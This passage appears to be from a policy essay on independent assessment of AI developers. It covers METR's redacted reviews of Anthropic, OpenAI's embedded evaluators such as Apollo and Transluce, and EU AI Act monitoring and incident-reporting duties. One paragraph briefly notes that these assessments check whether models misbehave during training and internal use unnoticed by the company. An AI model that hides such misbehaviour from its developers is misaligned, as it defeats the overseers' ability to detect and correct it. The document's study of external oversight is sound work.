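Giving outside evaluators access to a company's evidence doesn't guarantee that readers can check their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, and said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. When a UK parliamentary committee asked for the full report, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026).

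Outside review can still be useful when a company judges its own results against a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer could have late outcomes reviewed in the same way by giving outsiders its written stopping rule before launch, then the unaided test results on each test date.

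OpenAI named four outside assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies models' internals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the six-week pilot as not comparable to such access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can see the models' raw reasoning. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

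Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

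Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and need the company's involvement to talk in depth with employees it hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

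The assessments' subject matter leaves a larger gap in the evidence about late outcomes. The work at OpenAI focuses on whether models misbehave during training and internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. That matters for detecting hidden differences between models, but it won't show how a year of using ChatGPT affects a student. To measure that, an assessor would need permission to compare randomly assigned groups of users and to contact some of them months later.

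### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or marks students' work. Under Article 72, the provider must write a monitoring plan and collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could reveal some kinds of feedback. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

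These duties suit sudden failures better than slow ones. A serious incident means something like a death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights, so a gradual loss of skill would rarely count. The Act doesn't require a provider to keep a holdout or test people without the system. A marking tool could remain accurate for years while students who rely on its feedback get worse at spotting their own mistakes, and its provider could still comply with the monitoring duty. The high-risk rules don't cover a general chatbot unless its provider intends it for one of the listed uses.

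The high-risk duties also have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A school that buys a marking tool before 2 December 2027 can write its own monitoring terms into the contract, including a yearly test that students take without the tool and a right to cancel if their results fall below an agreed level.
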